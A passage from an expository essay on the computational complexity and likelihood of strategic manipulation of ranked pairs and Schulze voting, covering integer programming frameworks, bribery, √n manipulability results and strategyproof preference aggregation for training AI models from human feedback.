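Their method uses integer linear programming, which finds whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints. This suits voting because the unknowns are counts. If the possible rankings are numbered from 1 to m!, the unknown vᵢ is the number of coalition ballots with ranking i. There are m! unknowns however many raters take part, and mathematicians have known since 1983 that integer programs with a fixed number of unknowns can be solved in polynomial time.

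Some rules, such as the Borda count, fit this format directly. Under Borda, C wins if neither A nor B has a higher score. Each score is a known number plus a weighted sum of the unknowns, so two linear constraints are enough.

Two panels of 25 raters show that neither ranked pairs nor Schulze can be handled this way. The last column of the table averages the two panels.

| Ballot | First panel | Second panel | Average |
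|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Winner under both rules | C | C | B |

C wins in the first panel because C leads A by 9 and A leads B by 9, and both leads are larger than B's lead of 7 over C. C also wins in the second, beating each rival by 1. If two sets of counts satisfy a linear constraint, so does their average, so any list of linear constraints that holds for both panels also holds for the third column, which is their average. But B wins in the third column, where C leads A by 5, B leads C by 3 and A leads B by only 1. Therefore, no list of linear constraints on the ballot counts alone can be equivalent to "C wins".

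Adding variables can sometimes get around an obstacle of this kind, but Hemaspaandra and colleagues reported that they had been unable to cover either rule with a single integer program. Instead, they split the problem into cases and wrote an integer program for each.

Treating each weighted majority graph as a separate case would work, since the margins determine the winner, but it again gives only an XP algorithm. The k ballots can leave each margin at any of k + 1 values, so there may be as many as (k + 1)^(m(m−1)/2) graphs to check, and this number grows with the coalition. Assuming that no margin ever exceeds some constant would avoid this growth, but then every head-to-head contest would have to stay nearly even however large the panel became, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues thought that most natural elections are not like this.

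Recording only who wins each head-to-head contest leaves out too much information. Earlier researchers used such a table for Copeland, where it is sufficient. But in the 23-rater election, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A both before and after the two raters switch their ballots, and the winner still changes from B to C.

### What a framework records

Between these two extremes lies the information that ranked pairs actually uses, which is the order of the margins by size. Hemaspaandra and colleagues called their solution a "winner-set certification framework". For ranked pairs, it describes one possible course of the count without giving any numbers. It records:

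- for each pair of policies, which one leads, or that they are tied;
- the order in which the developer considers the pairs;
- for each pair, whether the developer skips it because earlier arrows have already settled it and, if not, which policy goes above the other.

The third item follows from the first two and the tie-breaking rules, so with q = m(m−1)/2 pairs of policies there are at most 3^q · q! frameworks. For three policies the bound is 162, regardless of the number of raters.

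Each framework already determines the winner. What remains is to find out whether the coalition can make the count follow that course. Let nᵢ be the number of honest raters who cast ranking i. The margin of X over Y after the coalition has voted is

D(X,Y) = Σ (nᵢ + vᵢ) over rankings with X above Y − Σ (nᵢ + vᵢ) over rankings with Y above X.

The nᵢ are known, so every margin is a linear expression in the unknowns. The integer program then needs three groups of constraints:

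- Every vᵢ is at least 0, and together they add up to k.
- D(X,Y) ≥ 1 wherever the framework has X leading Y, and D(X,Y) = 0 wherever it has a tie.
- When a pair comes up, its margin is at least as large as that of every pair still to come. If the tie-breaking order would have put the later pair first, the margin must be larger by at least 1.

With four policies there are six pairs, so checking that the right pair comes up first takes five comparisons.

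The whole algorithm is a loop:

1. List every framework for m policies, and discard those that contradict themselves.
2. Keep the ones in which the target wins or, if the coalition wants to block a policy, the ones in which that policy does not win.
3. For each of these, write the integer program and solve it.
4. If some program has a solution, the values of vᵢ are the ballots to cast. If none has, no manipulation exists.

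The last step is safe because every possible set of ballots makes the count follow one of the frameworks on the list.

### The two raters' problem, framework by framework

In a small example, the two raters who prefer C vote alongside 21 others. On those 21 ballots, C leads A by 5, B leads C by 5 and A leads B by 3. Suppose that when margins are equal, the developer considers the pair B and C first, then A and C, then A and B.

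With 23 raters no pair can tie, so each pair has two possible leaders. That gives eight patterns of leads and six ways to order the leads by size, or 48 frameworks, and C wins in 16 of them. In 14 of these 16, C leads B. Two raters can reduce B's lead over C from 5 to 3 but cannot reverse it, so the integer programs for these 14 frameworks have no solution.

The other two frameworks both contain the cycle in which C leads A, A leads B and B leads C. In both, the developer considers the pair B and C last and skips the arrow from B to C. The frameworks differ in which of the other pairs the developer considers first.

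Take the framework in which the developer considers A and C first and A and B second. One of its constraints is that A's lead over B must be larger than B's lead over C:

D(A,B) ≥ D(B,C) + 1.

Let ACB stand for the number of coalition ballots that rank A first, C second and B third, and similarly for the other five rankings. Written out in full, the constraint is

3 + (ABC + ACB + CAB) − (BAC + BCA + CBA) ≥ 1 + 5 + (ABC + BAC + BCA) − (ACB + CAB + CBA).

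Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

2 · (ACB + CAB − BAC − BCA) ≥ 3.

Since the unknowns are whole numbers, the expression in brackets must be at least 2. The coalition has only two ballots, so each must be either A, C, B or C, A, B. The framework also requires C's lead over A to be at least as large as A's lead over B, which rules out casting A, C, B twice. In the two remaining solutions, either both raters report C, A, B, or one reports C, A, B and the other reports A, C, B. These are the only pairs of ballots that make C the sole winner.

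In the last framework, the developer considers A and B before A and C. A's lead over B then has to exceed C's lead over A, which is possible only if both raters rank A first. Those rankings reduce C's lead over A to 3. B's lead over C is still at least 3, and the tie-breaking order puts B and C before A and C, so this program has no solution either.

Testing all 21 pairs of ballots would be quicker for two raters. But a coalition of 2,000 would have the same short list of frameworks and the same six unknowns, with larger numbers in the constraints.

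### Solving the integer programs

This loop is fast because of a result by Hendrik Lenstra. In *Integer Programming with a Fixed Number of Variables* (1983), he proved that for any fixed number of unknowns d, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a system of linear constraints has a whole-number solution. Without a limit on d, the problem is NP-complete.

The constraints define a region in d-dimensional space, and the question is whether that region contains a point with whole-number coordinates. This is hard to decide because the region may be long and thin enough to pass between such points. Lenstra dealt with this in four steps.

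1. Stretch the space until the region is roughly round. It then contains one ball and fits inside another with the same centre, and the ratio of their radii has a limit that depends only on d.
2. Stretching the space turns the whole-number grid into a slanted one. Describe this grid by a set of steps that are nearly at right angles to one another.
3. Look for a grid point near the centre. If it lies inside the region, stop.
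4. If it doesn't, the region must be narrow compared with the longest step of the grid. Only a limited number of parallel slices of the grid can then meet the region, and each slice is a smaller problem with d − 1 unknowns. Solve each one in the same way.

The limit on the number of slices also depends only on d, so adding raters does not create more branches to search.

This does not quite prove fixed-parameter tractability, because in Lenstra's own analysis the degree of the polynomial grows exponentially with d. Since d is m!, that would again give only an XP algorithm. Hemaspaandra and colleagues relied on a sharper bound from a 2006 textbook by Rolf Niedermeier, under which the number of arithmetic operations grows linearly with the input once d is fixed. With that bound, the numbers of frameworks and unknowns affect f(m) but not the exponent.

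Lenstra wrote that he had designed the algorithm "for theoretical purposes only" and expected it to be useful in practice only for small d. Hemaspaandra and colleagues likewise said of their bribery algorithm that f(m) is so large that it "does not provide an algorithm for practical use".

### Manipulation as a way of adding raters

Hemaspaandra and colleagues first solved control by adding voters, and did not write out the loop separately for manipulation. In control by adding voters, an organiser has a panel and a pool of further raters whose ballots are known, and may add at most k of those raters. Here vᵢ is the number of raters with ranking i whom the organiser adds. It cannot exceed the number of such raters in the pool, and the vᵢ cannot sum to more than k. The rest of the program is as above. This problem is fixed-parameter tractable under both rules (their Theorem 5.3).

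Theorem 5.6, on manipulating ranked pairs, follows easily from the result on adding raters. If the organiser's pool contains k copies of every possible ranking, choosing k raters from it amounts to choosing k ballots for a coalition. The only difference is that an organiser may add fewer than k raters, while every member of a coalition votes, so one constraint has to change from "at most k" to "exactly k".

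The theorem covers attempts to elect a policy and attempts to block one. It holds for any tie-breaking order that is easy to compute, whether the file lists every ballot or lists each ranking with a count. The theorem is unnecessary for Schulze because manipulating it is easy on a slate of any length.

With three policies, though, a coalition doesn't need integer programs. Hemaspaandra and colleagues gave a direct argument. Ranking a policy higher never harms it under ranked pairs, so every member of the coalition may as well rank the target p first. This fixes the margins between p and its rivals a and b. Suppose some set of such ballots elects p, and a ends up above b in the final ranking. The developer must have settled the order of a and b from their own margin, because settling it indirectly would have required placing a or b above p. If the whole coalition now reports p, a, b, a's lead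 over b stays the same or grows. The developer may then add the arrow from a to b earlier, but this doesn't harm p.

The coalition therefore has only two ballots to test: p, a, b and p, b, a. In the 23-rater election, the ballot C, A, B succeeds in electing C, whereas the honest ballot, C, B, A, elects B. A similar but longer argument works for four policies, where six rankings have p at the top.

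With five policies the shortcut can fail. In a proof about weighted votes, Hemaspaandra and colleagues constructed an election in which the coalition succeeds only if its members split evenly on which of two rivals to rank higher, so they cannot all cast the same ballot. Five or more policies therefore require a general method such as the loop over frameworks, and with five, each integer program already has 120 unknowns.

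### Bribery

For bribery, Hemaspaandra and colleagues use one unknown for each pair of rankings, which counts the raters moved from the first ranking to the second. This makes (m!)² unknowns, or 36 for three policies and 576 for four. They add constraints so that no ranking loses more raters than it has and the total number of changes stays within the briber's limit. The margins depend only on how many raters leave each ranking and how many arrive at it, so 2 · m! unknowns would be enough, or 12 for three policies.

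In the 23-rater election, one bribe is enough. Changing a single rater's ballot from B, C, A to C, A, B raises A's lead over B from 1 to 3 and cuts B's lead over C from 3 to 1. C then wins outright under both rules. The coalition needed two ballots to get this result because its members already ranked C first and could not reduce B's lead over C any further.

Bribery is also hard under Schulze, so Hemaspaandra and colleagues needed a framework for that rule too. For each winner X and each other policy Y, the framework specifies a path from X to Y and, on every path from Y back to X, one arrow claimed to be no stronger than any arrow on the first path. If these claims hold, Y does not beat X. For each losing policy, the framework specifies a rival claimed to beat it. The claims about paths are the same, except that the weak arrow on each path back to the rival must be strictly weaker than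 every arrow on the rival's path.

For example, in the cycle where C leads A, A leads B and B leads C, a framework can defend C against B with the path from C through A to B. The direct route back has only the arrow from B to C, so that is its weak arrow, and the constraints are D(C,A) ≥ D(B,C) and D(A,B) ≥ D(B,C). On the other route back, through A, the weak arrow runs from A to C. Every claim compares two margins, so the same kind of integer program can test it.

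Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2009) had already used Lenstra's theorem in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* to show that many bribery problems are in P when the number of candidates is fixed, even if the file gives only the number of voters with each ranking. Hemaspaandra and colleagues contributed a set of cases that is detailed enough for Schulze and ranked pairs but does not depend on the size of the panel.

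### Choosing the slate

An organiser who controls the slate can try every option without integer programming. With m policies, an organiser who wants policy p to win by deleting others has at most 2^(m−1) slates to check, since p has to stay. For six policies that is 32. Dividing the policies for a preliminary round gives at most 2^m possibilities. The organiser runs the count one to three times for each slate or division. This works for every rule whose winner is easy to compute.

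In the 23-rater election, an organiser who knows the ballots can make any policy win by deleting at most one other. B wins on the full slate, C wins without B, and A wins without C.

Adding policies is different because the number of possibilities depends on how many drafts the organiser has in reserve. A developer with 30 spare drafts could add any of 2^30, or about a billion, sets of them. A short final slate does not make the problem fixed-parameter tractable. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that making a policy win under Schulze is W[2]-hard when the parameter is the number of drafts the organiser may add. Complexity theorists take this as strong evidence that no algorithm can keep the exponent in its running time from growing with that number.

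Their proof adapts Parkes and Xia's construction for adding candidates. It replaces exact cover with the hitting set problem, which is to decide whether k items can be chosen so that every set in a given collection contains at least one of them. The spare drafts represent the items, and the policies already on the slate represent the sets.

In practice, this hardness gives raters little protection from a developer who wants a small slate. There are 4,526 ways to add at most three of 30 drafts, and a computer can run the count on each.

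### Later algorithms

Researchers have long been uneasy about results that rest on Lenstra's theorem. *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time* (Knop, Koutecký and Mnich, 2018) quotes a warning from a 2014 list of research challenges that such results might be "of classification nature only", along with a call for more direct algorithms. The function f(m) is typically doubly exponential, with m in an exponent of an exponent.

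Knop and colleagues brought this down to a single exponential for many rules. They give each rater a separate block of about m² unknowns, which describe that rater's ballot after the bribe, instead of grouping raters by ranking. The integer program then grows with the panel, but it consists of many blocks with the same structure, joined by a few shared constraints. An algorithm for programs of this shape takes time exponential only in the size of a block. Separate blocks also allow each rater to have a different price, which the older method could not easily handle.

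The running time is 2^O(m⁶ log m) · n³ for the most common rules, where n is the size of the input. Their theorem covers:

- scoring rules such as Borda, in which no place on a ballot is worth more than m points;
- every rule that elects a Condorcet winner and needs to know only who wins each head-to-head contest, such as Copeland;
- maximin, the Bucklin and fallback rules, and a form of approval voting;
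- the Kemeny rule, but with a much larger f(m).

Schulze and ranked pairs are not on this list. Both depend on the sizes of the margins, so the class that contains Copeland does not include them. The method could probably be extended to them, however. A framework for ranked pairs compares sums over all raters, which the shared constraints can express, and the number of frameworks is only singly exponential in m, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Knop and colleagues expected their approach to cover many more rules.

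*A Unifying Framework for Manipulation Problems* (Knop, Koutecký and Mnich, 2018), a second paper by the same authors, points to the same conclusion. It treats the number of kinds of voter separately from the complexity of the rule. If linear inequalities can describe what it takes to win, its algorithm takes time exponential only in the number of inequalities and polynomial in the number of kinds of voter. Borda needs m − 1 inequalities, and Copeland needs a number that grows with m². One framework for ranked pairs also needs about m² inequalities, because it only has to compare each pair of policies with the next pair in the order.

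Integer programming has also become faster. *The Subspace Flatness Conjecture and Faster Integer Programming* (Reis and Rothvoss, 2023) gives a randomised algorithm that takes time (log 2d)^O(d) for d unknowns. It can replace Lenstra's algorithm inside the loop over frameworks, but the number of unknowns is still m!, which is 720 for six policies.

These improvements slow the growth in computation as slates get longer, but they may not help on a short one. For three policies, the m⁶ in Knop and colleagues' exponent is already 729, while the older integer program for manipulation has only six unknowns.

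## The case that computation was never the main obstacle

A fast algorithm can find a coalition's winning ballots only if such ballots exist. In the 23-rater election, two raters could elect C because B led C by only 3 votes. If B had led C by 9, with the other two margins unchanged, no ballots from those two raters could have elected C. On this view, whether manipulation succeeds depends on how many raters coordinate and how close the vote is. Conitzer and Walsh observe that under almost every rule a large enough coalition can easily make any option win, so the problem is hard to compute only when there are few manipulators.

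### Why √n is the threshold

Suppose that 1,000 raters rank the policies independently and that every ranking is equally likely. Each rater adds either +1 or −1 to the margin of policy A over policy B, so the margin averages zero and has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. A coalition that casts k more ballots can shift the margin by up to k either way, so it can decide the contest between A and B whenever the margin among the other raters is smaller than k.

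| Coalition size (k) | Chance that it can decide A against B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 7.6% |
| 11 | 27% |
| 31 | 67% |
| 101 | 99.9% |

At first, each extra member adds about 2.5 percentage points. Deciding one contest doesn't by itself make the manipulation successful, because the coalition might get the same result by voting honestly. But to change the winner under ranked pairs or Schulze, false ballots have to change who leads some contest or which of two leads is larger. With random rankings, the leads and the differences between them are also of the order of √n.

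Xia and Conitzer turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (2008), the result that Parkes and Xia had to answer when they recommended ranked pairs. It covers rules in which each ballot contributes a list of numbers and the winner depends only on how the totals compare in size. For ranked pairs and Schulze, the list can hold +1 or −1 for every ordered pair of policies, and the totals are then the margins. The theorem needs some assumptions, which common rules satisfy when rankings are uniformly random. It has two halves:

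- If the coalition grows no faster than n^p for some p below 1/2, the chance that the vote is manipulable is at most a constant times n^(p − 1/2), which tends to zero.
- If the coalition grows at least as fast as n^p for some p above 1/2, but more slowly than n, the chance that it can elect any policy it likes tends to one. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially in n^(2p − 1).

The theorem gives the order of growth but not the constant. For 1,000 raters, √n is about 32, but that doesn't mean a coalition of ten will fail or one of 100 will succeed. The coalition's chance of success can also approach zero slowly. With p = 0.4, increasing the panel from 1,000 to a million raters increases the coalition from 16 to 251 and only halves the bound on its chance of success.

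Finding the ballots may be easy in typical cases, even on a long slate. Conitzer and Walsh describe a method, published by Conitzer and Sandholm in 2006, that works for many rules. The coalition tries arbitrary ballots and notes the winner. Then, for each other policy, it tries ballots that put that policy first and the noted winner last. The method finds every policy the coalition can elect if there are at most two of them and the rule satisfies a weak monotonicity condition. Simulations suggested that a coalition able to change the outcome usually has only two possible winners to choose from. In the 23-rater election, honest ballots elect B, so the two raters who want C would try C, A, B, which is the ballot that elects C.

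### Ranked pairs and Schulze are equally exposed

Uniformly random rankings are a crude model of any real panel. Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, replaced them with a "semi-random" model, in which chance and worst-case choices both play a part:

1. An imaginary adversary gives each rater a probability distribution over rankings. The adversary picks the distributions from a fixed set so as to make manipulation as likely as possible.
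2. Each rater draws a ranking independently from that rater's distribution.
3. A further adversary may alter up to a fraction ψ of the ballots.

The question is how likely it is that some coalition of at most k raters can then gain by misreporting. When ψ is zero and the panel is large enough, the answer for ranked pairs, Schulze, maximin, Copeland, instant runoff and the Borda count is

Θ(min{k/√n, 1}).

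Θ means the chance lies between two constant multiples of the expression. So the chance rises roughly in proportion to the coalition's size until k is about √n, and quadrupling the panel only halves the chance for a small coalition of fixed size.

The result assumes that every ranking has at least some fixed minimum probability for every rater, and that the adversary can choose distributions that average out to uniform. Raters can still have strong leanings, for example with half the panel leaning towards one set of rankings and the other half towards the opposite set. Xia proved that the chance is at most a constant times k/√n for distributions that don't average out to uniform.

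If ψ is above zero, even a single manipulator's chance of success stays above a positive constant, however large the panel. The altered ballots represent correlation among raters' opinions. In a panel of a million, 1% of the ballots is 10,000, or ten times √n, which is enough to bring the vote to the point where one rater decides the result.

The same formula gives the rate at which opportunities to manipulate become rarer under ranked pairs and Schulze, although manipulating ranked pairs is NP-hard and manipulating Schulze is easy. This is the strongest evidence against choosing ranked pairs for its hardness. Xia's paper also gives tight bounds for bribery and for adding or deleting voters, which fills much of the gap that Parkes and Xia had pointed out in defence of ranked pairs.

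A coalition's chance of success also depends on its goal. Xia found that under scoring rules such as Borda, the chance that k of n voters can elect the lowest-scoring of m policies is of the order of (k/√n)^(m−1). With four policies and a coalition a tenth the size of √n, that is about one in 1,000 rather than one in ten.

Xia warns that the constants may grow exponentially with the number of policies, which is less of a concern with four policies than with forty. One rule could also be several times more exposed to manipulation than another with the same order of growth. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, points out that the formula therefore cannot rank the rules.

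### How often a lone rater can gain

Several researchers have strengthened the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by proving that opportunities to gain from a false ballot are not vanishingly rare.

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, imagined drawing every ballot at random and then replacing one rater's ballot with another random one. Let Mᵢ be the chance that the replacement gives rater i a result that i prefers. They proved that

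M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ ≥ C · ε⁶,

where C is a constant. The quantity ε measures how far the rule is from being unmanipulable for a trivial reason. It is the smallest share of all possible elections whose outcome one would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship or a rule that only ever elects two of the options. It follows that at least one rater has a chance of the order of 1/n of gaining from a ballot picked blindly.

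The paper acknowledges that the constant C is "extremely low". A better bound, with ε² and a reasonable constant, holds for rules that treat all options alike. That bound does not cover ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaking order, because the order favours some policies.

Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended the result to any number of options. In their version, the chance that some rater can gain in a uniformly random election is at least

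ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ · n⁶⁷ · m¹⁶⁶).

For 1,000 raters and three policies, Mossel and Rácz's lower bound on the chance of manipulation is less than one in 10³¹⁹. They aimed to show that the chance shrinks only polynomially and did not try to find the best numbers. They concluded that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". Xia's formula is far more informative for ranked pairs and Schulze. It gives a lone rater a chance on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of raters.

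Friedgut and colleagues acknowledged limits to what such theorems imply. With three options, computation was never a barrier for a lone voter. With more options, a few voters might be able to manipulate easily while most could not. They also noted that real votes may be far from uniformly random, an objection that applies to much of the evidence for this position.

### When one policy has a clear lead

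When raters broadly agree, margins grow in proportion to the number of raters, n, rather than to √n. Xia's general theorem shows that if the expected margins are far from any point where the winner changes, the chance of successful manipulation is exponentially small until the coalition reaches a fixed share of the panel, and it may stay that small however large the coalition gets.

In Durand's model, each rater adopts one reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Any number of raters may join a coalition to manipulate the vote, provided they would benefit. As the panel grows, the chance that a vote is manipulable tends to one if θ is below a critical value and to zero if θ is above it. Durand proved that ranked pairs, Schulze and maximin all have the same critical value.

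For three policies, that value is 1/7. To see why, take 1,200 raters whose ballots match the model's averages exactly, with A, B, C as the reference ranking:

| | θ = 10% | θ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who rank A, B, C | 300 | 400 |
| Raters with each other ranking | 180 | 160 |
| A's lead over B | 120 | 240 |
| Raters who prefer B to A | 540 | 480 |
| C's lead over A if they all report B, C, A | 240 | 80 |
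| Winner after they do | B | A |

A is the honest winner in both columns. The raters who prefer B to A already rank B higher, so they cannot reduce A's lead over B. They can elect B only by ranking C above A to create a cycle in which A's lead over B is the weakest link. As a share of the panel, A's lead over B is θ, while C's lead over A can reach at most (1 − 4θ)/3. The two are equal when θ is 1/7. Above that value, no coalition can elect B, so the difficulty of computing a manipulation doesn't matter.

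Below 1/7, the coalition may still have to be large. In the left-hand column, 122 raters, about a tenth of the panel and more than three times √n, are enough to elect B. They all have to vote B, C, A, which means 121 of them change their ballots from B, A, C and one changes from C, B, A. If that last rater forgets, B's lead over C equals A's lead over B, and under ranked pairs the tie-breaking order may then elect C, the last choice of the other 121. Conitzer and Walsh call a false ballot "safe" if it never leads to a worse result than voting honestly, however many of the coalition follow the plan. The ballot B, C, A is not safe for those 121 raters. Organising a coalition may therefore be harder than computing its ballots, although in an online vote one person with many accounts could avoid the problem.

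Instant runoff does better in this model. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) proves that its critical value is zero, so even a slight shared leaning protects a large enough panel. The protection comes from a Super Condorcet Winner, Durand's term for an option with more than an average share of first places in every subset of the options that contains it. In the left-hand column, A has 480 of 1,200 first places when all three policies are present, against an average of 400, and 660 against either rival alone. The 540 raters who prefer B cannot eliminate A before the final round, where A beats B. The critical value for plurality voting is (m − 2)/(3m − 2). For three policies this is 1/7, the same as for ranked pairs and Schulze, so those two rules are no more resistant than plurality on that slate.

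Instant runoff has well-known costs. It can reject a Condorcet winner, and raising a policy on some ballots can make it lose.

Nobody's preferences literally follow Durand's model, but it fits real data fairly well. In the Netflix and FairVote datasets of real rankings, it mostly ordered the voting rules correctly by how often they could be manipulated. The overall rates differed greatly between the datasets, though, and the model doesn't predict how much the raters in a vote on AI policies would agree. A developer might expect less agreement than usual, because there is little need to vote on uncontroversial choices.

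### Removing the reason to misreport

If the success of strategic voting depends on the number of voters and the closeness of the vote, a developer cannot rely on difficult calculations to prevent it and has to change what raters stand to gain. Friedgut and colleagues list payments and restrictions on preferences as the two best-known ways around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) restricts preferences in the setting where a model is trained on people's comparisons of its outputs.

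In the model, each of L labelers compares N pairs of outputs. A labeler's reward for an output is a weighted sum of d known features, such as how cautious or detailed it is, and the labeler usually prefers the output with the higher reward. A strategic labeler answers as if their weights were different, to pull the trained model towards their own preferences. The developer wants to maximise the average reward across labelers. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain in expectation by using false weights, whatever the others report.

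Existing methods fail this test. Suppose there are two features and the model can give one of two responses, R or S. R scores 1/2 on both features, while S scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second.

| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2's true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| True average | 1/2 | 3/8 |
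| Labeler 1's false report | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average with the false report | 1/4 | 3/8 |

When the labelers answer honestly, a method that maximises average reward picks R. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the method picks S. Labeler 1 then gains 1/4, while labeler 2 loses everything. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the damage can be much worse, because one labeler who exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about can bring the average reward close to zero when a nearly maximal one was available. They also cite earlier work showing that standard training on human comparisons implicitly uses the Borda count, which is easy to manipulate.

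In the worst case, though, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/L of the best possible average reward, where L is the number of labelers. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By that theorem, a strategyproof method must either follow one labeler, whom all the others may disagree with, or choose between two fixed outputs, which may be worthless to everyone.

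Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate strategyproofness under extra assumptions. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons by maximum likelihood (the "MLE" in the name).
2. Put a confidence region around each estimate.
3. For every combination of weights from these regions, take the median across labelers for each feature separately.
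4. Score each way the model could behave by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the behaviour with the highest score.

Taking the median of the labelers' weights removes most of the benefit of exaggeration. If three labelers give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third labeler claims 100. The average would rise from 4 to about 34. Labelers still have some incentive to lie because the developer can only estimate their weights. But the possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/N) as each labeler makes more comparisons, provided those comparisons cover the whole range of behaviour the model might learn.

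The shortfall from the best average reward is of the order of √(d/L) + L · √(d/N), ignoring logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. Having more labelers (L) reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons (N) to keep the second term constant, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

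The guarantees assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the developer can set each feature's average level independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear rewards and restricted sets of behaviours to future work. Their definition also covers manipulation by only one labeler at a time, whereas the √n results concern coalitions.

The independence assumption does not hold for a vote on a short slate, because each draft policy is a fixed bundle of features. A developer choosing among three drafts cannot take the caution of one and the level of detail of another. The developer could come closer to meeting the assumption by splitting the drafts into yes-or-no questions and settling each by majority vote. No rater would then gain by lying, as long as each rater's preference on one question did not depend on the answers to the others. Drafts of a model specification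 may be hard to split this way, since a rater might accept permissive rules on medical questions only if the model also has to give warnings.

Payments don't require the options to have any such structure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that reward truthful answers to subjective questions even when nobody can check them. It also covers schemes modelled on Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, in which participants pay for the harm their reports cause others. A developer could write such payments into paid annotators' contracts, but charging members of the public for their influence on a vote would be much harder to justify. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

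## How much computing a manipulation takes with three to seven policies

Hemaspaandra and colleagues' bribery algorithm for Schulze is impractical largely because it has to test so many frameworks. A Schulze framework compares two policies by specifying a path from one to the other and a weak arrow on every path back. With four policies, five paths lead from any policy to any other, and there are 36 ways to pick a weak arrow on each of the five return paths. A single comparison can therefore take 5 × 36 = 180 forms. Each winner needs three comparisons, and each loser needs one, with any of three rivals. Multiplying over all four policies gives about 10²⁷ frameworks, compared with 13,824 for three policies.

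The list for ranked pairs is shorter. Its bound is 3^p · p!, where p is the number of pairs of policies, which gives 524,880 for four policies and about 2 × 10¹¹ for five. If a solver took a millisecond per integer program, it would need about nine minutes for four policies and almost seven years for five.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues mention one way to shorten the list but say they were not focused on its length. A coalition could shorten it greatly if every member put the target first. It would then know the target's margin against every other policy before the search begins, and only the margins among the other policies could vary. With four policies and an odd number of raters, this leaves 6!/3! = 120 orders of the margins and 2³ = 8 patterns of leads, or 960 frameworks. Five policies leave 9,676,800, which the same solver would finish in under three hours. Six leave about 10¹³, which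 would take it about 350 years.

The honest ballots narrow the search further. A coalition of k raters can move a margin by at most k, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than k among the honest raters or reorder two margins that differ by more than 2k. For example, ten manipulators on a panel of 1,000 raters cannot change the order of any two margins more than 20 votes apart, so the solver can skip every framework that reverses that order.

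### Searching the ballots directly

With three or four policies, a coalition manipulating ranked pairs doesn't need integer programs. If it can make its target win at all, it can do so by having every member cast the same ballot with the target first. It therefore has only two ballots to test for three policies and six for four. Under Schulze, a shared ballot is enough for any number of policies, and the one that Gaspers and colleagues construct always ranks the target first, so there are 720 ballots to test for seven policies. The number of ballots to test doesn't depend on the size of the coalition.

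With five or more policies, a coalition facing ranked pairs may have to split its members among different ballots. The crudest exact method lists every possible split. If every member ranks the target policy first, there are (m−1)! possible ballots for m policies. A coalition of 100 can split among the six ballots possible with four policies in 96,560,646 ways, and among the 24 possible with five policies in about 5 × 10²⁴ ways.

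A better method keeps track of margins instead of ballots, because two sets of ballots that produce the same margins also produce the same winner. The number of margins among the other policies is (m−1)(m−2)/2, and k ballots can leave each of them at k + 1 values. There are therefore at most

(k + 1)^((m−1)(m−2)/2)

cases. A program can build the list by adding one ballot at a time and merging duplicates. The true number is lower, because some combinations of margins cannot occur. If every member ranks X above Y and Y above Z, for example, then every member also ranks X above Z. For 100 members and four policies, the bound is 1,030,301 and the exact number is 686,901.

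The table compares these methods for a coalition of 100. All the entries follow from the formulas above, not from timed runs.

| Policies (m) | Frameworks, 3^p · p! | Combinations of ballots, target first | Combinations of margins, at most | Shared ballots, target first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 162 | 101 | 101 | 2 |
| 4 | 524,880 | 96,560,646 | 1,030,301 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10¹² | 24 |
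| 6 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10⁶⁴ | 10²⁰ | 120 |
| 7 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10¹³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 720 |

The last column is enough for Schulze, if a shared win counts as success, on every slate in the table, and for ranked pairs with up to four policies. The other three columns apply to ranked pairs. At a million counts per second, the search over margins takes one second for four policies, 12 days for five and more than three million years for six.

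A smaller coalition has far fewer combinations of margins to search. With ten members and five policies, there are at most 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, which take two seconds to search. With six policies, there are at most 2.6 × 10¹⁰, which take about seven hours.

A coalition needs only one set of ballots that works, so it can try the most likely sets first instead of searching them all. With five policies, it might test the 24 shared ballots and then every way of splitting its members between two of them. For 100 members, that adds 276 pairs of ballots with 99 splits each, or 27,324 counts. Seven policies would require about 26 million counts, which would take less than half a minute. This search would find the even split between two rivals that Hemaspaandra and colleagues used to show that identical ballots can fail with five policies. It could miss a manipulation that needs three or more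 different ballots, so a failed search doesn't prove that the vote is safe.

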